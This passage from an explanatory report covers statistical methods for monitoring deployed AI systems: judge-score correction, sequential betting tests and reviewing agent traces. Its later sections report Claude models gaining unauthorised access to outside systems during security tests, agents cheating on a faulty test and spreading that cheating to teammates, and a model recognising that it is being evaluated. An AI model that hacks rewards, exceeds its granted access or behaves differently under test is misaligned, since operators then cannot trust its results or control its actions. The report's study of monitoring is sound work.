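| Judge's score | 76.0% | 76.2% |

The score stays at about 76%, so the team sees no decline. If another update restored the judge's specificity to 0.8 in August while quality stayed at 77%, the score would fall to 73.9%. The team would then look for a fault that arose in August, although the assistant had got worse a month earlier.

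### Correcting the score

The team can work backwards from the score to the true quality. The formula for the score is the same as

score = (1 − specificity) + quality × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and solving it for quality gives

true rate = (score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For June, this gives (0.76 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.56 / 0.7, or 80%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which statisticians developed in the 1970s for imperfect tests.

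If the team still used June's error rates in July, it would calculate 0.562 / 0.7, or 80.3%, and conclude that quality had improved slightly. With the correct specificity of 0.7, it would get 0.462 / 0.6, or 77%. People have to label some recent answers because the team can't tell from the judge's scores alone that its specificity has changed.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that scoring more answers with the judge makes the score more precise but leaves the uncertainty about the judge's error rates unchanged. The paper also warns against choosing a judge by its overall accuracy. If 95% of answers are good, a judge that accepts every answer is 95% accurate, but its score would stay at 100% even if quality changed. Its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0, so the correction would require dividing by zero.

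Specificity is especially hard to measure when bad answers are rare. At Netflix, people label about 300 explanations a week while a test is running. If 5% were bad, that would be only 15 a week. An estimated specificity of 0.8 would be uncertain by about 0.2 either way, so a drop to 0.7 would probably go unnoticed.

A team can collect bad examples deliberately. Netflix's initial set of about 900 labelled explanations was 54% failures, far more than in live use, and included examples that experts wrote to be difficult. But the correction works only if the judge is as likely to accept a bad example from the set as a bad answer from the live service, which may not be true of examples chosen for their difficulty.

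Netflix also uses its judges to filter the explanations members see. If a judge rejects an explanation, the system tries again up to three times and then drops it. Every explanation members see has therefore passed the judges, and only people can find out how many of those are bad.

### AI-written text on the web

Researchers who measure the spread of AI-written text have the same problem, because a detector could flag more pages due to either more AI text or more false alarms. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran detectors on 5.1 million web pages collected between 2019 and August 2026.

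Almost no web pages contained AI-written text before 2022, so the researchers could treat nearly every flag on pages from those years as a mistake. Most operators have no comparable period for which they already know the answer. In benchmark tests, the researchers had set their main detector to flag 1% of human-written English text as AI-written. On real pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. An operator who relies on a judge's published error rates could be wrong by as much.

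The researchers had no such labels for later years, when both the writing and the AI models behind some of it had changed. They therefore let the detectors' sensitivity and specificity shift once after 2021 and estimated the size of the shift within loose limits. The table shows how the result depends on that choice.

| Assumption | Pages with AI-written or AI-edited text, August 2026 |
|---|---|
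| The detectors' error rates never changed | 27.7% |
| The error rates shifted once after 2021 | 23.6% |
| The share of AI text never changed, so the detectors caused the whole rise | 5.2% |

The model with a single shift fitted the data much better than the other two. But in a smaller trial, Visokay and colleagues let specificity drift gradually, and the estimate for the latest pages ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. They couldn't tell from the data which kind of drift was right. Human labels would answer that question for an assistant, but nobody can reliably identify a web page as AI-written by reading it.

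### Scoring everything and checking a sample

Prediction-powered inference avoids the need to estimate the judge's error rates. The judge scores every answer, people check a random sample of the same answers, and the team adds the average difference between the two:

estimate = judge's average over all answers + sample average of (human label − judge's label)

Suppose the judge accepts 7,620 of 10,000 answers in July, or 76.2%. People check 500 of them and disagree with the judge on 72, approving 38 that it rejected and rejecting 34 that it accepted. Their approval rate is therefore (38 − 34) / 500, or 0.8 percentage points, higher than the judge's on those 500. Adding that to 76.2% gives an estimate that people would approve 77.0% of all the answers.

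The uncertainty comes from both parts of the sum. The variance of the judge's average is 0.762 × 0.238 / 10,000, or about 0.00002. The variance of the difference is about 0.144 / 500, or 0.00029, where 0.144 is the share of answers on which people and the judge disagree. The total is about 0.00031, and its square root is 1.75 percentage points. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of 77.0% ± 3.4 points, or 73.6% to 80.4%.

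This works even if the judge changed the day before, because the sample measures how the current judge behaves on current answers. A poor judge makes the interval wider but doesn't bias the estimate.

The method doesn't always save much work, however. The table compares what a team could learn from the same 500 human labels in July.

| Method | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ± 3.7 points |
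| Correction with sensitivity and specificity | ± 5.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ± 3.4 points |
| The same, with a better judge that people disagree with on 4% of answers | ± 1.9 points |

Without a judge, people would have to label about 580 answers to get an interval of 3.4 points, so this judge saves only about 80 labels. The better judge saves about 1,300.

The judge narrows the interval only if people disagree with it on less than roughly quality × (1 − quality) of answers. At 77% quality, the limit is about 18%, and at 95% it is less than 5%, so a better assistant needs a more accurate judge. If people disagreed with the judge on 10% of answers from a service with 95% quality, 500 labels would give an interval of ± 2.8 points with the judge and ± 1.9 without it. The team can reduce this problem by giving the judge's labels less weight in both parts of the formula. In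 the July example, a weight of about 0.6 would narrow the interval to ± 3.0 points.

Lee and colleagues calculated when correcting a judge's scores for its sensitivity and specificity works better than using human labels alone. If the two rates are equal, both must be above about 85% when half the answers are good, and above about 89% when 80% are good. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

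Correcting the judge's score with its sensitivity and specificity is more useful when the labels are old but the judge hasn't changed. Suppose quality was 80% in June and has since fallen to 60%, while the judge's error rates have stayed the same. The judge's score falls from 76% to 62%. Adding June's average difference of four points gives 66%, which is too high, while correcting with June's sensitivity and specificity gives the true 60%. Both methods need new labels once the judge changes.

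Rare errors remain a problem for all these methods. At T-Tech's rate of critical errors, 500 random answers would contain only three or four such errors. A team can read more of the answers that the judge flags and give each one less weight in the average, but it must still read some unflagged answers to find errors the judge misses.

### Rescoring reference answers

Labelling 500 new answers after every update would be expensive. A cheaper way to notice a change in the judge is to have the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled reference answers. The answers and labels stay the same, so if the scores move by more than the usual noise, the judge must have changed.

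Li tested this in simulations that used real judges' scores. Switching from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash raised most scores slightly, by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 reference answers and one rescoring for every five ordinary answers, the monitor detected the switch in all 60 runs on an assistant's answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 reference answers and a quarter as many rescorings, it detected the switch in only four of 60 runs for the assistant's answers and four of 60 for the summaries.

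In another test, Li gave the same judge stricter instructions, which lowered the scores as if the assistant had got worse. Using the reference answers, Li correctly identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs on the assistant's answers. Sunkavalli found that 20 reference essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes, but the smallest change required about 100.

Reference answers are less reliable for measuring how large a change is. The switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 lowered scores by 0.45 standard deviations on Zhang and Yang's 48 reference proposals but by 0.73 on the 220 others. The two versions gave different pass-or-fail decisions on 33% of the other proposals, and on 19% after Zhang and Yang used the reference proposals to adjust the new scores. A reference set also can't show how the judge handles kinds of question that didn't exist when the team chose the set.

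### When experts disagree or standards change

All these calculations treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues, for example, assume that people agree or have a fixed rule for settling their differences. That rule can greatly affect the score. Suppose every expert would approve 70 of 100 answers and reject 10, and each expert has a 60% chance of approving any of the other 20. Measured quality would average 82% if one expert read each answer, but about 72% if five experts read each answer and all had to approve it. A team can choose either rule, but it can't compare scores from before and after a change of rule.

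Mistakes in the labels distort both the measured quality of the answers and the apparent accuracy of the judge. Suppose 80% of answers are good and an assessor mislabels a random 10% of all answers. Measured quality would then be 74%, and a perfect judge would appear to have a specificity of only 69%, because almost a third of the answers labelled bad would really be good. Before concluding that the judge is inaccurate, a team should have several people label the same answers independently to see how often they disagree.

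Experts may also disagree because they value different things. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues score accuracy, safety and usefulness separately, since a health answer can be accurate but dangerous, or accurate and safe but too complicated for the patient to use. Two doctors may agree on all three scores and still disagree about whether the answer is good enough. Separate scores help show why experts disagree, but someone still has to decide how much each score counts.

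Using the same rubric, or written set of scoring criteria, doesn't guarantee consistent scoring. Zhang and Yang kept the rubric the same, but the scores still moved when the model applying it changed. At Netflix, when a judge's agreement with human raters falls too far, a language model proposes new wording for the judge's rubric, which people review. The revision may improve the judge, but it also changes the measure, so scores from before and after aren't comparable unless the team rescores some old answers with the new rubric.

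Reference answers can also become outdated. If T-Tech shortened its bonus deadline, a judge that applied the new rule would reject a reference reply with the old date, and the judge would appear to have got worse. Li acknowledges this limit and recommends refreshing the set periodically. T-Tech could relabel the affected replies on the day of the change and score one month's conversations by both the old and the new rules. If quality were 80% by the old rules and 74% by the new ones, the six-point difference would come from the rule change, and the assistant would need updating to follow the new rules.

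This works only when somebody knows the standard has changed. If customers gradually come to expect shorter replies, or assessors slowly get used to an assistant's style, there is no obvious time to relabel anything.

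## How can an alarm be trusted when it is checked every day?

If a statistical test has a 5% false alarm rate, the overall chance of a false alarm stays at 5% only if the team runs the test once. If the team runs it on new answers every day for 30 days and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Over a year, the team would get about 18 false alarms on average.

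If a team adds each day's answers to the earlier ones and tests the growing total, every check can still raise a false alarm by chance, so the overall risk grows with each check. According to *Always Valid Inference* (2015), the probability of a false alarm can reach 100% if the team never stops collecting data. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated a survey with no real effect and tested it after every ten respondents. Ordinary tests produced far too many false positives, while a test designed for repeated checks kept the false positive rate below 5%.

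Sequential tests stay valid however often a team checks the results, so the team doesn't have to divide the 5% false-alarm rate among a fixed number of checks. Dividing it among 30 checks would allow each one only 0.17%, which would make each test much weaker. It also wouldn't suit a live service, which has no planned last day.

### Betting against a claim

Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain these tests as a form of gambling. Suppose an operator claims that its assistant's error rate is at most r. A bettor who doubts this starts with a capital of 1 and chooses a stake λ before each answer is checked. The check then multiplies the capital by

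1 + λ(x − r)

where x is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. If the true error rate is exactly r, the bet is fair, and if it is lower, the bettor loses on average. The bettor has an advantage only if the claim is false, so a large capital is evidence against the claim.

Ville's inequality determines how large is large enough. If Kₜ is the capital after t answers and the claim is true, then

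P(Kₜ ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α

The chance that the capital ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20, even if the betting never ends. To see why, imagine many bettors who each start with 1 and stop if they reach 20. Fair bets can't raise their average capital above 1, but if more than 5% of them reached 20, the average would exceed 1 even if all the others had nothing.

The team can therefore check the capital after every answer and raise an alarm when it reaches 20. This threshold is slightly cautious. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a team can use a lower one if it commits to an end date.

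### How much to stake

Suppose the claim is that at most 10% of answers are wrong, and the stake is 2. Each error multiplies the capital by 2.8 and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.8. If the true error rate is 30%, a typical run of 20 answers contains six errors, and the capital is 2.8⁶ × 0.8¹⁴, or about 21. The alarm therefore sounds after about 20 checked answers.

If the true error rate is 15%, the same run contains three errors, and the bettor loses half the capital. Average capital across many bettors would still rise by 10% per answer, because a few lucky ones would become very rich. But a typical bettor's capital shrinks by about 3.5% per answer, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is less than 40%, so most such monitors would never reveal that the claim is false.

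A stake of 0.5 works better here. It multiplies the capital by 1.45 for an error and 0.95 for a correct answer, and typically reaches 20 after about 250 answers. In general, if p is the true error rate, the logarithm of the capital grows on average by

g = p ln(1 + λ(1 − r)) + (1 − p) ln(1 − λr)

per answer, and the alarm takes about (ln 20)/g answers. The table gives the results for a claimed limit of 10%.

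| True error rate | Stake of 2 | Stake of 0.5 | Best stake for that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 answers | 40 answers | 20 answers |
| 20% | 110 answers | 90 answers | 70 answers |
| 15% | Capital usually shrinks | 250 answers | 245 answers |
| 12% | Capital usually shrinks | Capital usually shrinks | 1,400 answers |

Small declines take many checked answers to detect, even with the best stake, because halving the gap between the true rate and the limit roughly quadruples the number needed. An operator that checks 25 answers a day could detect a rise to 30% within a day but would need about two months to detect a rise to 12%.

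The best stake depends on the true error rate, which nobody knows in advance. One solution is to split the capital equally between a bettor who stakes 2 and one who stakes 0.5. Ramdas and colleagues point out that an average of valid bets is also valid, as long as the team fixes the shares before seeing the data. In the worst case, one bettor has to reach 40 alone, which takes about 24 answers at an error rate of 30% and 300 at 15%. The team can also adjust the stake as it goes, using only earlier answers.

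Repeated checking can require more answers than a single planned test. Some runs take much longer than the typical 250 answers, and for an 80% chance of detecting the rise to 15%, the bettor who stakes 0.5 needs roughly 350 to 400, compared with about 250 for a planned test. However, a team that used the planned test would have to wait for all 250 answers even if the error rate had jumped to 30%.

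A valid monitor can still be useless. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) points out that a bettor who always stakes nothing never raises an alarm, false or real. Teams should therefore ask both how often a monitor raises false alarms and how quickly it would detect the decline they care about.

### Faults that begin later

A bettor who starts while the service is working well may have almost no capital left when it fails. Suppose the error rate is 5% for the first 100 answers and then jumps to 30%. With a stake of 2, the bettor's capital falls to about a ten-millionth of its starting value by the time of the jump. The alarm then takes about 125 more answers to go off, compared with about 20 if the betting had started at the jump.

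Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by adding a new bettor with a capital of 1 at every answer. The alarm depends on the bettors' total capital, so those who start just after the fault begins aren't held back by earlier losses. The team doesn't need to track them separately. If L is the factor for the latest answer, the new total is

Mₜ = (Mₜ₋₁ + 1) × L

Because new money is constantly added, a false alarm will usually come eventually even if the claim stays true. The guarantee is instead that the average wait for one is at least as many answers as the threshold. A threshold of 20 would guarantee an average wait of only 20 answers. At 25 checks a day, a team that wants to average at least a year between false alarms needs a threshold of 9,125. It would then detect a jump to 30% within about 60 answers.

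Shin and colleagues tried their method on eight seasons of scores from the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. With a threshold of 1,000 games (more than ten regular seasons), the method detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

A team can instead limit the chance of ever having a false alarm, but *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that this often delays detection.

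### Adding an automatic judge

All these checks require someone to decide whether an answer is wrong. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of human labels by combining sequential monitoring with prediction-powered inference, which uses a small human-checked sample to correct a judge's scores. Their method has four steps:

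1. Before release, the team estimates the model's normal error rate and calculates an upper bound U for it.
2. At each later step, people label a few random cases, and another model labels a larger batch. The method corrects the automatic labels with the human ones.
3. It averages the corrected error rates of all steps so far and subtracts a margin for uncertainty. The result, Lₜ, is a lower bound that holds at every step at once with a chosen probability.
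4. It raises an alarm when Lₜ exceeds U plus a tolerance that the team has set.

The guarantee holds even if the judge is inaccurate, but it requires a random human-labelled sample at every step and a measure of error with fixed limits, such as 0 for right and 1 for wrong. The method uses only past data to adjust how much weight it gives the judge.

In the main language-model experiment, the small model Qwen2-VL-2B answered benchmark questions. From step 200, the researchers gave it harder questions, chosen because another model had failed on them. The running average of its error rate exceeded the permitted limit at about step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 for a monitor that used only the human labels.

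The judge therefore cut about 30 steps from a delay of 250. People labelled one answer per step and the judge labelled 15, so it took 7,500 automatic labels to save about 30 human ones. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the alarm came at about step 450, which shortened the delay by about a third.

By default, the researchers allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. A stricter limit of 5% would make these delays in raising real alarms even longer.

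Zhang and colleagues also tested a conventional image classifier, whose average error passed the limit at step 600 as the pictures became noisier. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 using human labels alone. A third monitor, which used no new labels, raised no alarm during the test.

The running average is a weakness in long-term use because the longer a service has worked well, the longer a failure can go undetected. Suppose the normal error rate is 10%, the tolerance is five percentage points, and the rate suddenly rises to 20%. The average takes 200 steps to reach 15% if the rise comes after 200 good steps, and 2,000 steps if it comes after 2,000.

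A team could restart the average every month, though each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. It could instead test the current error rate, as *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) proposes. Zhang and colleagues chose the average to detect lasting declines rather than brief faults.

### Learning what to look for

An operator may not know what kind of change to expect. A monitor that counts complaints about deadlines will miss a change in tone, while one that compares whole conversations may not be sensitive enough to detect a change in either. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) use a betting monitor that learns what to bet on.

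Before each new item arrives, the bettor uses the earlier items to estimate when a change might have happened, then trains a classifier to tell the items before that point from those after it. The classifier scores the new item, and the bettor wins if this score is higher than the average for a stored set of normal items. If nothing has changed, a new item should score about the same as the stored ones on average, whatever the classifier has learned. The bettor can therefore revise this estimate and retrain the classifier at every step without gaining an unfair advantage.

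Zhou and colleagues tried two main kinds of bettor. One uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text or picture. The other uses yes-or-no questions. To produce them, a language model extracts key phrases from every item, software groups the phrases into topics, and the language model turns the fastest-changing topics into questions. An ensemble averages the two bettors' capital.

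The stored set only approximates normal data, so the false alarm guarantee is also approximate, though it gets closer to exact as the set grows. In simulations, 30 items were enough to keep the false alarm rate close to or below the intended level.

In a test on restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned ambience rose from 52% to 88%. The bettor with yes-or-no questions found the topic on its own and was only slightly slower than a monitor given the true difference between the old and new reviews. A fixed monitor set to look for ambience was surprisingly slow, because the researchers' written description of the change translated poorly into embeddings. The ensemble was fastest on two sets of bird photographs, in which yellow bills or white crowns became more common.

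The most realistic test used clinical notes from the University of California, San Francisco, which an AI scribe drafted and rheumatologists edited. The researchers compared the edits from 60 days before and after a known update to the scribe's model. The learning monitors detected the change much faster than the fixed ones, and the ensemble and embedding bettors were the fastest.

The yes-or-no questions were slower but helped explain the change. For instance, doctors less often had to remove unnecessary or redundant material from the drafts. A typical run cost $13.59 for up to 250 notes.

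These results are promising for a hospital whose supplier doesn't announce its updates. But the artificial changes were large, and the scribe test involved a single update in one department. Like D3M, the method works without labels for correctness, so it can detect that the data has changed but not whether the answers have got worse.

As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, the false alarm guarantee also requires the language model that answers the yes-or-no questions to stay the same.

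### The sample still has to be random

A sequential test guards against the false alarms that come from repeated checking, but it can still mislead a team that reviews an unrepresentative sample of answers. Suppose an assistant's true error rate is 8%, but reviewers read only conversations that led to complaints, 30% of which contain errors. A bettor with a stake of 2 would reject the claim that the error rate is at most 10% after about 20 answers, even though the claim is true. If reviewers chose only short, easy conversations, a real decline might never cause an alarm.

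Random human checks can make up for a bad AI judge. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) simulated judges that were biased, made similar mistakes or all failed on the same 8% of cases. The false alarm guarantee held each time because people audited a random selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system used in practice, in which a language model labels content that may break a platform's rules and people check a random selection every day.

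Conventional models have the same problem, and delayed labels make it worse. If a fraud team bet on each payment as its label arrived, chargebacks would dominate the early results. To avoid this, the team would have to wait until the complaint period for a group of payments had ended and then include them all. The payments it had refused would still be missing.

### Slow declines

Suppose an operator checks 700 answers a month, and the error rate rises steadily by one percentage point a month. A bettor with a stake of 0.5 who starts on the day the rate passes 10% will typically need almost five months to raise an alarm, by which time the rate is nearly 15%. Adding bettors later helps because they avoid the early months, when this stake usually loses money.

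With a fixed limit, the evidence at least keeps growing as the decline continues. A team that compares each month only with the previous one may never notice a steady change of one point a month. Monitoring-by-betting has no fixed limit on errors, and its theory assumes a single abrupt change.

All of this also applies to conventional models. A fraud detection model with the same error rates would need the same number of labels, but chargebacks may provide thousands of them, with no need to pay people to read conversations.

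### Many groups at once

An average can hide a failure in one group of users, so a team may want to test each group separately. But with 20 independent groups and a 5% false alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

The simplest correction is to multiply the threshold by the number of groups, which here raises it from 20 to 400. Because capital grows exponentially, this only doubles the number of answers needed from the affected group, to about 40 for a rise to 30% and 500 for a rise to 15%. Getting enough answers from each group is harder. If 700 monthly reviews are split equally among 20 groups, each group gets 35, and the rise to 15% takes about 14 months to detect.

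*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) uses a rule that lowers the threshold when several groups show evidence of a change. With 20 groups, one group alone would need a capital of 400 to raise an alarm, but five would need only 80 each. The rule limits the expected share of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of any false alarm. It doesn't require the groups to be independent, which is useful because one server fault may affect many of them.

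This limit doesn't hold at every stopping time if the team keeps adding new bettors. Even when nothing has changed, a team that waits long enough will eventually get an alarm, and every group in that first report will be a false alarm. Dandapanthula and Ramdas therefore limit errors relative to how long the team expects to monitor. In their simulation of 100 groups over 400 steps, a 5% error limit required a threshold of 800,000 for a single group.

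Fraud teams also test many countries, merchants and card types at once, so they need similar corrections, though they usually have more labels to divide among the groups.

### Alarms about harmless changes

A correct alarm doesn't always mean the model needs repair. The change that Zhou and colleagues detected in the clinical notes was real, but many rheumatologists said the update had improved the drafts. Automatically reversing every update that caused an alarm would have made the service worse.

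Conventional models produce such alarms too. In *Which Loans, Not How Many*, Xu (2026) monitored models that predict which US mortgages borrowers will repay early. When interest rates fall, many people refinance, so early repayments can exceed the forecast even if the model still identifies which borrowers are more likely to repay early. The lender may then only need to adjust the predicted total.

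Xu uses a separate betting monitor for each of the two questions. The first tests whether the overall level of repayments is too high or too low. The second takes each month's number of repayments as given and tests whether the link between the model's scores and which loans are repaid has become too weak. From January 2016 to August 2025, the first monitor raised alarms for both a model that Xu retrained every year and one left unchanged since 2015, while the second raised none.

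A separate test for any change in the link, even one within the permitted range, found that the link had weakened in the older, unchanged model by April 2018. In simulations where the link stayed constant, this test raised a false alarm in only about 2% of runs. The meaning of the older model's scores had probably changed, but Xu's evidence didn't show that the link had fallen below the acceptable limit.

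An operator can make a similar distinction by setting separate limits for easy and hard requests. One example is the assistant whose error rate rose from 10% in January to 17.5% in June only because customers asked harder questions. A bettor staking 0.5 against an overall limit of 10% would raise an alarm after about 130 answers. Bettors against limits of 5% for easy requests and 30% for hard ones would have no advantage, because those are the assistant's usual error rates.

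## How can long tasks and delayed effects be monitored?

Checking answers one at a time works well for an assistant that looks up a rule and replies, but less well for an agent that works on a task for hours, because a mistake in the third step may not cause problems until the ninetieth. It also misses effects that appear months later, such as the loss of a skill that people have stopped practising. An operator therefore has to examine how the agent reached its result on long tasks, and track the people who used the model over time to detect late effects.

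### Errors over many steps

If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. With 99% success per step, an agent completes 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of its 100-step tasks. With 98.5%, it completes only 22%. A drop of half a percentage point per step is hard to detect, but it would reduce the number of completed tasks by two fifths.

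Real agents don't fit this formula well because they can recover from errors, for example by reading an error message and trying something else. If an agent makes an error in 1% of steps but repairs 80% of its errors, only 0.2% of steps do lasting damage, and it completes 82% of 100-step tasks. If it then starts repairing only 60%, it completes 67%. An operator who counted only errors would miss this decline because the error rate would still be 1%.

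Errors also cluster in certain tasks. Suppose an agent fails at 10% of the steps in one task out of ten and at none in the other nine. Its average success rate per step is 99%, but it completes about 90% of its tasks even if it never corrects an error. The success rate per step is therefore a poor guide to the share of tasks completed, which the operator has to measure directly.

### What the final result leaves out

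A trace can include an agent's recorded reasoning as well as its steps and their results, according to *When to Intervene?* (2026). Naveed and colleagues list several problems that a check of the final response can miss, including loops, unnecessary tool calls, partly finished work and a correct answer reached through an unsafe action. For example, an agent might free up disk space by deleting a backup, and the result would look right until somebody needed the backup.

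The final result is still worth checking, because a sensible-looking trace can end in a wrong answer. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, compared automatic labels on up to 1,000 traces from each of eight models. The labels recorded whether the answer was correct, whether the agent had visibly rechecked its work, and whether a fault had spread to later steps, and they often didn't match. Several models rechecked a calculator's results in arithmetic but never rechecked the same calculator's results in chemistry.

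The labels were sometimes unreliable. Those for rechecking were the worst, with a kappa of 0.29 in human review. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.29 means about 65% agreement. Adeniji and colleagues also found that time limits and server failures changed what the labels measured. An agent that ran out of time may have been about to succeed, so its run should count as unfinished rather than failed.

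### How well automated review finds failures

People can't read many traces that are hundreds of steps long, so operators use language models to review them. But *TraceSIR* (2026) reports that long traces can exceed the amount of text a model can process and often lead to meaningless or invented findings. It proposes first condensing each trace into a structured summary, which helps only if the summary keeps the step that went wrong.

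The usual way to test a reviewer is to compare its findings with errors that people have marked. *CodeTracer* (2026) uses precision, the share of flagged steps that contributed to the failure, and recall, the share of contributing steps that the reviewer flagged. If a trace contains six contributing steps and the reviewer flags four, three of them correctly, its precision is 75% and its recall is 50%.

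A reviewer's findings can all be correct even if it misses most of the errors. The strictest score in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) is the share of a reviewer's findings that match a marked error in both place and type. TRAIL, a public benchmark, has 841 marked errors in 148 traces. A reviewer that reported only one of them, with the correct place and type, would score 100% despite missing the other 840.

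Some methods can diagnose failed runs accurately. The method in *AgentTrace* (2026) ranked the true cause of a failure first in 94.9% of 550 cases, from 90% in financial trading to 100% in legal document analysis. But diagnosis starts with a run that is known to have failed, and finding those runs is a separate problem. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs contain a serious failure, and a reviewer catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the other 9,900. Only 90 of the 585 flagged runs, or about 15%, would be real failures.

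Missed failures are harder to count than false alarms. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, built an automated monitor to look for cheating in its test transcripts. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples that people had found by hand. AISI still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. The check may overstate the share of cases the monitor catches, since people probably find the most obvious cases first.

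A reviewer also can't find failures in traces it never receives. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests that a configuration error had connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan relied on a search by an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth case. Anthropic noticed the omission while collecting transcripts for the evaluator METR.

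Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but a search that caught only half of all such cases would still have had a 6% chance of finding all four. Anthropic also already knew about the four when it designed the search.

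These methods may become less effective. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude from AISI's tests of new models that many properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

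Agents that work together can influence one another, which no test of a single agent can reveal. Vaid (2026) studied this influence in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. The paper, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, examines reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check.

Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the test, so an honest agent would either fail it or report it. In many experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether the system had accepted each solution. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model behind most of the agents. These results come from several experiments, so small differences between rows may mean little.

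| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from teammates (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| A cheat with a note that an audit had reversed its acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Catching a bad payment with a conventional fraud model usually deals with that payment, whereas a rejected cheat can still serve as an example to other agents if it stays in their shared record. Vaid suggests that future research test whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops the spread.

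Agents sometimes also cheated without having seen an example. When agents working alone read that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team record and did not read that sentence. Models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

In a larger experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent always cheated. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. After three rounds, the overall share of agents that cheated had risen from 11% to 30% where the honest agents stayed silent, but was 12% where they posted warnings about the faulty test. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055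 agents followed the rule.

These experiments don't show how often cheating spreads in real services, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Still, the experiments give operators a good reason to test agents in teams as well as alone.

Influence between agents also makes samples less informative, because teammates' results aren't independent. If reviewers read m runs from each team, and the correlation between teammates' results is ρ, the variance of the measured error rate grows by a factor of

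1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 16 runs per team and a correlation of 0.2 between runs from the same team, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of 4, so 700 reviewed runs provide only as much information as 175 independent ones. Reading one run from each of 700 teams would avoid this loss.

### Memory and changing tools

An agent's history can affect how it handles its next task. Vaid gave some agents a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty team record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect depended on the full conversation.

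A fixed test set that starts every task with an empty conversation would miss problems caused by an agent's accumulated history. Clearing the history isn't always a good solution, because an agent can need it, as Claude Code did when a fault kept deleting its earlier reasoning. An operator can instead run some tests with histories like those that agents build up over weeks of real use.

An agent's tools also change. If a company renames a field in its customer database, for example, an agent's search might return nothing, and the agent might conclude that the customer doesn't exist. Tests that use stored responses from the old database will still pass, while tests that use the live database will fail without the operator knowing whether the agent or the tool is responsible. The operator can separate the two causes by running the same tasks both ways.

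### When a model recognises a test

A fraud model scores a payment the same way whether it comes from a customer or a tester, but a language model may detect that it is being tested. In 96% of AISI's pre-release test runs, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The finding is from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) gives the figure.

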